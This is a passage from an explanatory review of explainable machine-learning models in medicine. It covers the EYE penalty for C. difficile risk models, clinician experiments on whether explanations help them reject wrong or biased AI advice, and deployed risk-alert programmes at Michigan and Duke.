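The researchers tested EYE on 143,602 adult admissions to a large US academic hospital between 2010 and 2015. The records had 4,739 features, including 264 known risk factors identified by infectious-disease experts and from the medical literature. The researchers trained the models on the first five years and tested them on the last.

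They ranked each model's features by the size of their weights and measured credibility as the average precision of that ranking. This shows how near the top the 264 known factors come, and is 1 if they all come first. The weighted penalties in the table also used the experts' list, penalising features not on it up to three times as heavily.

| Model | Average precision | AUC | Weights close to zero |
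|---|---|---|---|
| EYE | 0.204 | 0.753 | 98.0% |
| Weighted LASSO | 0.033 | 0.764 | 88.4% |
| LASSO | 0.032 | 0.760 | 85.6% |
| Weighted L2 | 0.031 | 0.768 | 75.5% |
| Known risk factors only | 1 | 0.598 | 99.8% |

EYE's average precision is about six times that of the next best model. It is less than four times that of a random order, which would score about 0.056 because 264 of the 4,739 features are on the list of known factors. The rival models therefore ranked the known factors lower than chance would have.

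The EYE model also has only about 95 features with a noticeable weight, compared with about 1,160 in the model with the weighted L2 penalty. More than 60% of the 264 known risk factors therefore have almost no weight even in the credible model.

However, EYE had a slightly lower AUC than the model with the weighted L2 penalty. That model's AUC was 0.768, so it would put about 15 more pairs of patients out of a thousand in the right order than EYE. The researchers consider the performance comparable. Their standard requires no statistically significant difference from the best model, but they give no confidence intervals for these AUCs, so it is unclear whether EYE meets it.

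The known risk factors alone predicted poorly, with an AUC of 0.598. Much of the EYE model's performance must therefore come from features that are not on the experts' list. A doctor who saw a few familiar factors at the top of the display could easily but wrongly conclude that the model works mostly by the same reasoning as she does.

### What the agreement proves

A credible model is linear, so its weights accurately show how it computes the score, whereas a display can list familiar factors whether or not the model uses them.

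But the model's agreement with the experts is no evidence that the experts are right, because they supplied the list of features that the penalty favoured, and the researchers then measured agreement with that same list. In the example with the pharmacist's review, the data could not distinguish the two features. If the experts had listed the review instead, it would have received all the weight and the model would have been just as accurate. The data support only the claim that patients with both entries test positive more often.

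Doctors who don't know this may draw the wrong conclusion. The participants in Pittsburgh counted agreement with their own knowledge in the model's favour. That is reasonable if the developers trained the model without such a list, because its results could have contradicted what they knew. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the developers built it in, so a hospital that uses a penalty like EYE should tell its doctors that it does.

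The penalty can also hide a previously unknown cause. Suppose some infections are caused by a drug that doctors nearly always give together with a listed antibiotic. The model will tend to put the weight on the antibiotic, and nothing in the display will look odd. A LASSO model might have picked the other drug by chance, which could have led someone to ask why.

Wang and colleagues reply that EYE follows experts only where the data allow it. To test this, they shuffled the list so that random features replaced the known risk factors, then retrained the model. On the *C. difficile* data, the average precision fell to 0.031, while the AUC was almost unchanged at 0.748. They conclude that wrong expert knowledge does not severely bias the model, and that a low average precision could help people notice when the experts and the data disagree.

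They repeated the test on a public set of 4,000 intensive-care patients, where the task was to predict who would die in hospital from 130 features. The list of 16 known factors consisted of age and the 15 variables of SAPS-I, an older intensive-care score.

| | *C. difficile*: average precision | *C. difficile*: AUC | Intensive care: average precision | Intensive care: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
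| EYE, real list | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| EYE, shuffled list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |

This time the shuffled list did almost as well as the real one. The paper does not state whether it scored the shuffled model against the real list or the shuffled list, but its comments make sense only if it used the shuffled list. If so, the model ranked 16 randomly chosen features nearly as high as it had ranked the real risk factors, and a doctor who believed in the random list would have found the model credible.

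The researchers suspect that the overlap between features is the reason. For most measurements, the data contained the highest, average and lowest values over two days, and for the SAPS-I variables also the most abnormal value on the first day. A random list would therefore often include a feature closely related to a real risk factor, and the data would support it. The *C. difficile* result is reassuring about lists of irrelevant features, but the intensive-care result shows that the model can rely on a wrong list when its entries are correlated with the right ones. Medical mistakes are more likely to involve such correlated features, because an expert who is wrong about a cause has often noticed something that occurs alongside the real one.

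An experiment on artificial data also leaves the question open. The researchers created groups of correlated features and had simulated experts list some features from groups that had little to do with the outcome. EYE still achieved an AUC of 0.900, as good as any other method. But within each group, the researchers gave the true effect to the listed features, so the simulated experts could be wrong about which groups mattered but not about which feature in a group was the real cause.

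A hospital could run the shuffled test on its own data before it shows doctors a credible model. If random lists produce nearly as much agreement as the real one, the agreement is very weak evidence about the disease. The researchers also suggest a more modest use of the penalty, in which the list contains features that staff can change rather than known risk factors. The ward pharmacist would then see more drugs and fewer diagnoses, but she would still need other evidence that changing a drug would help.

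### Explaining medical codes with a simpler model

The EYE penalty works only for linear models. Wood-Doughty and colleagues looked for explanations that were both faithful and plausible for an existing neural network, DR-CAML, which has over six million weights. The network reads the summary a doctor writes when a patient leaves hospital and estimates which of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes apply. For each code, the researchers trained a linear model to reproduce the network's output from the words in the summary, and used the linear model's weights as the explanation.

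The faithfulness test compared the linear models' outputs with the network's on summaries that neither had seen in training. Scored against the network's yes-or-no answers, the linear models had an average AUC of 0.98 across the codes and predicted those answers much better than linear models trained on the real codes. As with any surrogate, close agreement does not prove that the linear models relied on the same words as the network.

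Plausibility was harder to measure because Wood-Doughty and colleagues had no clinician to rate their extracts. In earlier work on the same network, a clinician had read 14-word extracts from the summaries and judged whether each was informative about a code. The researchers trained a classifier on those ratings to predict how a clinician would rate the new extracts, and its predictions were correct about 67% of the time. It rated 65 of 99 extracts from the linear models as informative, compared with 48 of those chosen using the network's own attention weights. When the researchers allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges were 39 to 59 for the linear models and 34 to 52 for the attention weights. These ranges overlap, so the linear models' advantage may not be real.

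Even a real advantage would not show that the new extracts explained the network's predictions more accurately. If the network relied on words that clinicians find uninformative, a more convincing extract would be less faithful to the network.

The researchers also mention discarding the network and using the linear models to assign the codes. The linear models' weights would then be faithful by definition. Their average AUC on the real codes was only slightly lower than the network's (0.901 compared with 0.906). But when each system suggested its eight most likely codes for a summary, 48% of the linear models' suggestions were correct, compared with 70% of the network's. The researchers think this is partly because the linear models' outputs are not on a common scale, which might be fixable. Without a fix, a hospital coder would have to reject about four of the eight suggestions instead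 of two or three.

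## What explanations do to experts' decisions

A hospital coder can reject a wrong suggestion only if she notices it is wrong. Regulators hope explanations will help people notice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, note that recent guidance has called for AI models to include explanations as a protection against errors, although nobody had established that this works. An explanation could also do harm by convincing a doctor that a wrong prediction is right. Experiments can show which happens by having people make the same decisions with and without the explanation.

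### Satisfaction, agreement, accuracy and rejecting errors

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes and often treat one as evidence of another. The first is people's reported satisfaction with and trust in the system, usually rated on a scale from 1 to 5. The second is agreement, or how closely people's decisions match the model's output. The third is accuracy, or how often those decisions are right. The fourth is rejection of errors, or how often people reject the model's output when it is wrong.

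Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the model's output. It is appropriate when the person follows correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Following a wrong output is overreliance. A 2024 review led by Rosenbacke describes the challenge as getting clinicians to trust AI enough to use it willingly, without letting it override their own judgement when the AI is wrong.

An explanation can improve one outcome and worsen another. In a hypothetical example, doctors must answer yes or no, and an explanation makes them more willing to follow a model's prediction whether it is right or wrong. They then make fewer mistakes when the model is right but more when it is wrong.

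| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors follow correct predictions | 75% | 90% |
| Doctors follow wrong predictions | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy if 20 predictions in 100 are wrong | 70% | 74% |
| Accuracy if 40 predictions in 100 are wrong | 65% | 58% |

Agreement rises in both cases, but accuracy rises in one and falls in the other. The effect on accuracy reverses when about 27% of the predictions are wrong. A researcher could therefore find that this explanation helps or harms the same doctors, depending on how many wrong predictions the test contains. The first two rows are more useful to a hospital because it can combine them with its own model's error rate.

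When the Michigan *C. difficile* model ran live, only one alert in 38 was correct. If an explanation made doctors act on more alerts without helping them tell correct alerts from false ones, most of the additional responses would be to false alarms.

### What a test has to compare

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need a group that sees the prediction without the explanation. Otherwise they cannot separate the explanation's effect from the prediction's.

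Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2018) built a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen is likely to fall too low (*Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery*). They trained it on minute-by-minute records from over 50,000 operations. Su-In Lee, one of the researchers, told the University of Washington that anaesthetists were not satisfied with a prediction alone and had said, "We want to know why."

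In a study by Lundberg and colleagues, anaesthetists forecast low oxygen from the records of past operations, and did better when they had a system that showed them the predicted risk and the factors behind it. The researchers estimate that if anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of these events, they could anticipate 30% with the system's help. The study did not test the explanation separately from the risk figure, so the figure alone might have produced the whole improvement.

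*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment in which 121 participants, divided into three groups, diagnosed strep throat remotely with a model's advice. One group also saw figures on the model's performance, another saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and the third saw similar examples. Participants detected 10% of the infections on average with an ordinary clinical prediction rule, while the three groups averaged between 60% and 62% with the model's advice. The advice made a large difference in this experiment, but explaining individual predictions had no measurable advantage over showing performance figures.

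A test of explanations also needs to include some wrong predictions. *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* tested explanations of a model for Alzheimer's disease on five patients, all of whom the model had diagnosed correctly. The experts accepted both the diagnosis and the reasons for it in 71% of their answers, and only the diagnosis in another 14%. This is a fairly good result for plausibility, but the experts might have accepted a wrong diagnosis just as often.

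Researchers can also vary the explanation to test whether people respond to its content or merely to its presence. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses with a model's help. For 10 cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the contributions among the features. If clinicians made the same decisions with the shuffled explanations, the content of the real ones could not have been guiding them.

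### Whether clinicians catch a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues compared predictions with and without explanations, and deliberately made some of the predictions bad. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, the participants judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

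The clinicians assessed the first two cases without a model, to establish how well they did unaided. For the next six, they saw a model's predictions, and 226 of them also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model most. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

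Unaided, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat map recovered about 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so it may have helped somewhat or done slight harm, but it is unlikely to have undone the full loss. Most of the loss without heat maps came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

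The biased model's heat maps accurately showed its odd behavior, which should have warned the clinicians. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had considered the problem obvious, because the highlighted areas were unrelated to the disease, and had expected participants to stop relying on the model. Participants may have kept relying on it because a heat map shows which areas of an image affected a prediction, but not what information the model used from them. A clinician has to know that bone density reveals age and suspect that the model is using age as a shortcut. Radiologists might have done better than these participants, who mostly treat patients rather than read X-rays.

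### Wrong recommendations for antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) used explanations in words rather than images. They asked 220 US clinicians, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants in 17 written scenarios. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, with 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. A clinician's score was the rating of the drug she chose.

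Five scenarios had no recommendation. The other 12 had one that supposedly came from a machine-learning model, although the researchers had chosen it themselves. Eight of the 12 recommended a drug that the specialists rated best, and four recommended a poor one. The researchers paired the recommendations with four kinds of explanation:

- No explanation.
- A placebo, which said only that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes.
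- Four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation.
- Prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

| Explanation | Score with a correct recommendation | Score with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

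Without any recommendation, the clinicians scored 0.357. Wrong recommendations lowered this to 0.299 on average, while correct ones raised it only to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance. The clinicians would have scored 0.667 if they had followed every recommendation, so they ignored most of the correct ones.

Jacobs and colleagues draw attention to the lowest score, 0.262, which came from a wrong recommendation with a list of features and was significantly below the unaided score. But isolating the explanation's effect requires comparing 0.262 with the score for the same wrong advice without an explanation, which was 0.298. The confidence intervals for the two scores overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence that the features did harm. The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that none of the explanations reliably protected clinicians from wrong advice.

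The clinicians' impressions would have been a poor guide to how useful the recommendations were. They rated wrong recommendations almost as helpful as correct ones (3.40 compared with 3.52 out of 5), and their confidence in their choices hardly changed. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more useful and to make slightly worse choices.

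The experiment may underestimate how well doctors can learn to use a tool. The researchers told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, so they had no track record to learn from. A doctor who used one model every day might discover where it tends to fail.

### When readers can see the whole model

Heat maps and feature lists describe only part of what a model does. If this incompleteness were the main problem, people should catch more of a model's errors when they can see every weight. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. The participants, who were not specialists, estimated the prices of New York apartments.

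The model was a linear regression. Some people saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could also see the weights. Every group received the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in their decisions had to come from how the display presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of ten typical apartments and two unusual ones. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported being more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they followed it no more closely. Doing so would have made them more accurate on typical apartments, where the model's estimates were better than their own.

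The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, even when an apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to that price than people who could not, although seeing the $350,000 on their screens should have given them an advantage. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices reduced to one-tenth, gave the same result.

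Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they told some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who weren't told this, those who saw the weights did worse than those who didn't, as before. When participants were told, both groups corrected the model more and no longer clearly differed.

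The third experiment points to another possible remedy. About 1,000 people first estimated every price themselves and saw the model's predictions only afterwards. Seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting errors. Here the researchers also measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

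Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward a prediction. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the readable two-feature model as for the eight-feature black box. Participants also gave a black box about the same weight whether or not the display called it a human expert.

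People without medical training estimating apartment prices are in a very different situation from doctors judging patients. A doctor might notice an odd record more easily than they noticed an apartment's three bathrooms, or she might be more distracted because she has more to read. But both remedies would be easy to test on a ward. A *C. difficile* display could prompt the doctor to enter her own estimate before showing the score, and it could warn her when a patient's record was unusual or part of the drug history was missing.

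### Ratings and the doses doctors choose

Many studies ask experts what they think of an explanation without recording what they do with it. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP increased trust in a model's reading of heartbeats. All 12 saw the same reports, and none made diagnoses both with and without them, so the study could not show whether this trust would improve their work.

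Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) compared such ratings with behaviour in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors written sepsis cases based on real hospital records. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor worked through 12 cases spread over four conditions: the patient's data alone, the data with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the data with an AI recommendation, and the data with an AI recommendation and an explanation.

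| Information added to the patient's data | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are absolute differences, up or down, from the doses the doctors chose without extra information. The AI recommendation clearly influenced them, and the explanation did not increase its influence.

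Doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations 2.22 out of 5 on average, and senior doctors rated it 1.97. These ratings were unrelated to how closely each doctor followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may not be a valid way to judge medical explanations.

The AI system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five features on which the patient was closest to the group's average. It showed the doctor why the patient belonged to the group but not why patients in that group should receive a particular dose. Some doctors also said that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. An explanation of the dose might have had more effect.

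There is also no agreed correct dose for such patients, so the experiment measured how closely the doctors' doses matched the recommendation rather than how accurate they were. If the explanation had moved the doctors closer to the recommendation, nobody could have said whether that was an improvement.

### SHAP charts and clinical explanations

A later experiment did find that a better explanation changed what clinicians did. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) compared three displays. One showed only the system's result, another added a SHAP chart, and the third added both the chart and a clinical interpretation. The researchers varied the order of the displays to keep practice from favouring any one of them.

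Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical interpretation. Usability, on a standard scale from 0 to 100, rose from 60.3 with the result alone to 68.5 with SHAP and 72.7 with the clinical interpretation. Clinicians' confidence in using the system rose in the same order, from 2.75 to 3.30 and 3.49 out of 5. Trust, satisfaction and usability all correlated with acceptance, whereas the ratings that Nagendran and colleagues collected were unrelated to behaviour. One difference between the studies is that Nagendran's doctors rated the usefulness of one kind of explanation at the end, while the clinicians in the 2025 experiment rated three quite different displays.

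The result supports the common complaint that doctors struggle with bare SHAP charts. But greater acceptance improves decisions only if the advice is mostly right. A clinical interpretation might help a doctor judge whether the advice fits the patient, or it might simply make the advice seem more plausible, in which case she would accept wrong advice more readily too. The comparison does not show which of these effects a hospital would get. It also does not show whether the SHAP chart contributed anything, because the clinical text always came with one.

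### Brain scans and simulated patients

Accuracy has been harder to improve. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. Adding this explanation produced about seven more correct answers over 875 readings, a gain that was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may also account for some of the improvement.

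The same review describes a study that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or another method that highlights parts of an image. The counterfactuals did clearly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and the outcomes that improved were mainly self-reported. The reviewers judged only eight (15.7%) of the studies they covered to be at low risk of bias.

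Other researchers have moved from written cases to simulated patients. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined a mannequin, and an experimenter playing the nurse then asked them for a prescription. The researchers prepared recommendations for six patients with sepsis and classed each one as safe or unsafe. In a pilot, doctors agreed with 93% of these classifications. Classing advice by safety is a practical way to study wrong advice when no single dose is correct, because doctors can often agree that a dose is dangerous even if they disagree about the best one.

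*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a physical simulation from 2025, also used six scenarios with safe and unsafe advice. Doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the recommendation. Their first prescriptions varied widely, even though they had the same information. The researchers found no significant correlation between having unusual prescribing habits and accepting unsafe advice.

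### Why the results differ

The table lists what each explanation added where the experiment compared it with a prediction alone, or with the closest thing to it.

| Study | People | Effect of the explanation | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Accuracy 1.5 points higher with a standard model and 2.3 with a biased one; either may be chance | Written cases with X-rays |
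| Jacobs and colleagues | 220 clinicians | No reliable change in the quality of choices | Written cases |
| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 intensive-care doctors | No further change in doses | Written cases from real records |
| Neurosurgeons in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy 0.8 points higher; may be chance | Brain scans |
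| *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* | 121 participants | No gain in infections detected | Remote diagnosis exercise |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 lay people | Worse correction of large errors in three of four experiments, unless a message pointed out the oddity | Real and invented apartments |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* | Clinicians | More acceptance of advice, especially with a clinical interpretation | Written cases |

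Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different outcomes. The clearest positive result in the table is for acceptance. Most of the other favourable findings are ratings or, as with the anaesthetists, the combined effect of a prediction and its explanation. When researchers measured the effect of the explanation alone on experts' accuracy, it was small or undetectable.

The type of data seems to matter less. Explanations made little difference for X-rays, brain scans and the tables of measurements that intensive-care doctors read. But these explanations had different weaknesses. The heat maps left clinicians to work out what the model had concluded, the intensive-care display did not address the dose, and the antidepressant explanations described no real model. None of these experiments gave clinicians a complete and faithful account of a simple model, such as the relevant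 weights of a *C. difficile* regression. The apartment experiment came closest, but its participants were not experts.

Expertise may matter more. Nagendran and colleagues cite research on chest X-rays in which explanations of correct advice made doctors more accurate if they were not specialists in the task, but did not do so for specialists. Earlier work by the same group found that non-specialists were also considerably worse at rejecting bad advice. An explanation could therefore help non-specialists more when the model is right and harm them more when it is wrong. Years of experience had little or no relation to how closely the intensive-care doctors in Nagendran's study followed the AI, so seniority is a poor substitute for skill at the particular task.

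The share of wrong predictions varies a lot between experiments. It was zero in the Alzheimer's study and a third in the antidepressant study, while half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour's experiment used a biased model. On Jabbour's average figures, predictions alone would improve accuracy overall only if fewer than about one in five came from the biased model. With heat maps, the limit would be about one in three. The heat maps' average effect was positive whether or not the model was biased, so changing the mix would not make them harmful. The feature lists in the antidepressant study made almost no difference to choices after correct advice but lowered the score by 0.036 after wrong advice, so on average they would do harm if more than about 8% of recommendations were wrong. Both calculations rest on differences that may be due to chance.

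Time pressure is a possible reason, but it remains mostly untested. An explanation that takes a minute to understand might help in an office but not during a night shift, and none of the experiments in the table compared hurried doctors with unhurried ones. The doctors in Nagendran's study spent about 80 seconds on each case whether or not they saw an explanation, so when they saw one, they either read it very quickly or skipped part of the rest of the case.

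All the controlled results on medical decisions here come from written cases, stored scans or records, exercises, or simulated patients. None shows that an explanation changed the outcome for a real patient. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, an August 2026 review, lists the lack of evidence from prospective trials and the lack of a standard way to evaluate explanations among the field's critical gaps.

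Experiments with written cases could make doctors seem better or worse at catching wrong predictions than they are at work. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, ask the nurse what has changed, or start treatment and watch what happens. Any of these might expose a wrong prediction whose explanation had seemed convincing. But she may have several other patients waiting, and unlike the people in these experiments, she has no reason to think someone is checking whether she notices errors.

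## Risk models in daily use

Throughout 2023, staff at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, had a daily *C. difficile* risk score when treating patients. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025) compares that year with a twelve-month period before the programme began. The study covers infections and drug use across a hospital, which experiments with written cases cannot measure. But every doctor had the same alerts, so the study did not compare displays with and without an explanation.

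### The Michigan programme

The model was a logistic regression like the earlier Michigan ones. Each morning before rounds, it scored every patient who had been in hospital for more than a day and had not tested positive. The project team set the alert threshold at the 91st percentile of past scores. In a simulation on old records, that threshold caught 31% of infections, with a precision five times the usual infection rate. A patient whose score crossed the threshold counted as high-risk for the rest of the stay.

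In ten selected units, two alerts appeared when a doctor or physician assistant opened the chart of a high-risk patient. The first was a request to order a door sign telling everyone to wash their hands with soap and water, because the spores resist alcohol gel. The second listed ways to lower the risk, such as stopping unnecessary antibiotics and acid suppressants, checking a recorded penicillin allergy, and offering yogurt. Pharmacists throughout the hospital got a yes-or-no flag on the screen where they already reviewed medication. Doctors from the project team also read the highest-risk patients' charts and sent specific advice to the staff treating them.

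The table gives infections per 10,000 patient-days and drug use in days of treatment per 1,000 days present.

| | Before | After | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. difficile* infections | 5.76 | 5.65 | −0.11 (−1.43 to 1.18) |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam | 59.21 | 49.58 | −9.64 (−12.93 to −6.28) |
| Ampicillin-sulbactam | 20.45 | 17.63 | −2.82 (−4.59 to −1.03) |
| Clindamycin | 3.38 | 2.34 | −1.04 (−1.60 to −0.47) |
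| Cefepime with metronidazole | 9.00 | 10.98 | +1.98 (0.52 to 3.43) |
| Proton pump inhibitors (acid suppressants) | 255.69 | 249.94 | −5.74 (−14.36 to 2.28) |

The change in infections could easily be due to chance (*P* = .85), and its direction depends on a statistical adjustment. The raw rate rose from 5.0 per 10,000 patient-days (127 infections in 255,017) to 5.7 (148 in 261,892). The earlier year had more Covid-19 patients with no recent hospital stay or recorded illness, which kept its infection rate low. Tang and colleagues therefore matched its patients to those of 2023, which raised the earlier rate to 5.76, slightly above the later rate. They acknowledge that other differences between the two years may remain.

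The study could also have missed a worthwhile benefit. If the measures had prevented 30% of the infections in flagged patients, who account for about 31% of all infections, the overall rate would have fallen by only 9%, or about 0.5 per 10,000 patient-days. The confidence interval is too wide to distinguish that from no effect.

The evidence on antibiotics is stronger. Use of piperacillin-tazobactam fell by 16.8% among high-risk patients and did not change significantly among the others. A general shift in prescribing would probably have affected both groups, so the programme is a likely cause, although other efforts to reduce antibiotic use were under way at the same time. Some of the fall may reflect a switch to cefepime with metronidazole, which doctors can use for many of the same infections. Cefepime use rose, though not significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of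 drugs tested. Michigan Engineering's *Clinically deployed AI guidance for preventing C. difficile spread* reports that length of stay, readmissions and deaths did not increase.

### Ignored alerts and pharmacists' calls

The project team interviewed 17 of the doctors and other practitioners who had received the alerts. Six said they tended to ignore them, and ten could not recall what the alerts said. One resident described acknowledging and dismissing them, assuming that pharmacists were checking the antibiotics anyway. Each practitioner got only one or two *C. difficile* alerts a week, but these came on top of an estimated six to eight other alerts a day that needed a response. Practitioners already had alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts because there are so many, before the programme started.

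Doctors responded to the simplest request, which was to order a handwashing sign. Tang, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts with Artificial Intelligence*, report that 77% of the 2,151 flagged stays in the ten units led to an order for the sign, while 5% led to an allergy consultation. After each order, a nurse still had to put up the sign, and everyone who entered the room had to follow it. In an invented example, if nurses had put up 80% of the signs and staff had followed half of them, correct handwashing would have occurred on only 31% of entries to flagged patients' rooms. In practice, observers found that few people followed the signs. Staff blamed lack of time and the position of the sinks, which explaining a risk score could not have changed.

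The published descriptions of the two alerts mention an order request and a general list of recommendations, but no reasons for a particular patient's high score. *Healthcare AI Infrastructure CDI* describes the programme's software, which writes the model's predictions into each patient's record, where they trigger the alerts. Because the model is linear, the hospital could have calculated a faithful list of the features that raised each score. Doctors probably would not have read it, since most of those interviewed could not remember the much shorter text they had already seen.

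The pharmacists used the score differently. They already had a long list of patients to review, and the flag helped them decide whom to review first. A pharmacist then read the flagged patient's medication record and looked for a drug the patient could do without. All seven pharmacists whom the team interviewed had contacted the staff treating a flagged patient, and six said the new routine was not disruptive.

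The doctor therefore got a reason from a colleague rather than from the model. One physician assistant said that the pharmacists explained their requests to stop acid suppressants, but that lung transplant patients had to stay on them because acid reflux increases the risk of rejection. The pharmacists and the physician assistant could usefully disagree without knowing how the model had calculated the score, because they were discussing whether a treatment was justified. That justification has to hold whether or not the model used the same facts.

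The arrangement works partly because a mistaken flag does little harm. If a fault in the data feed causes the model to flag a patient, the pharmacist wastes some time, but she still suggests stopping only drugs that seem unnecessary. A hospital that changed drugs automatically in response to a flag would have a much greater need to know why the model flagged a patient.

Some intensive-care nurses also used the flag in a way the project team had not planned. When assigning patients, they avoided giving the same nurse a patient with *C. difficile* and a patient at high risk of it. They needed the score to rank patients well for this, but they did not need reasons for each score.

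### Trust without explanations at Duke

Duke University's hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a neural network whose predictions its staff could not explain. It estimates whether an emergency patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Human Body is a Black Box* how they built it and brought it into use. They made no deliberate effort to explain its output. US rules promote a standard treatment for sepsis whatever its cause, so knowing why a score was high would rarely change the treatment. Experts also disagree on which patients have sepsis, so there is no agreed account of the illness to check an explanation against.

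This argument does not apply well to *C. difficile*, where the right response depends on the patient. One patient may need a different antibiotic, while another may have no risk factor that staff can change.

The Duke team worried more about alert fatigue. An earlier warning system had shown pop-ups over 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. With Sepsis Watch, a specially trained nurse watches the scores on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient, and the doctor decides whether to treat. At the chosen threshold, one high-risk alert in five is correct.

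To earn trust, the team tested the network on Duke's own patients, where it achieved an AUC of 0.943 on six months of emergency visits, and presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. They ran it silently for three months before launch. They also registered a clinical trial in advance, set up an outside board to monitor safety, and discussed switching the system off if it did not improve care. Staff could consult a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled on a drug label, that listed the network's purpose, test results and limits. The sheet included a warning not to use the network in intensive care without further testing, and a statement that the network gives no reasons for high scores.

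A doctor can use such a sheet to judge how far to rely on the network in general, but not whether to doubt its prediction for a particular patient. A model can also test well and still have learned a dangerous pattern, as the pneumonia models did when they rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

The nurses soon began reading the patient's chart before phoning the doctor so that they could answer the doctor's questions, a step the designers had not planned. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation but a model's output does not, and that connecting the output to the decision takes considerable work.

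When a neural network flags a patient for sepsis, a nurse can find good reasons in the chart for treating her without finding out why the network flagged her. Suppose the network responds mainly to the timing of laboratory tests, and the nurse finds a fever and low blood pressure. The doctor has good grounds to look for sepsis, but neither of them has learnt anything about the network. If the nurse finds nothing, that is a useful warning that the score may be wrong. But a long chart will often contain a few plausible reasons even when the score is wrong.

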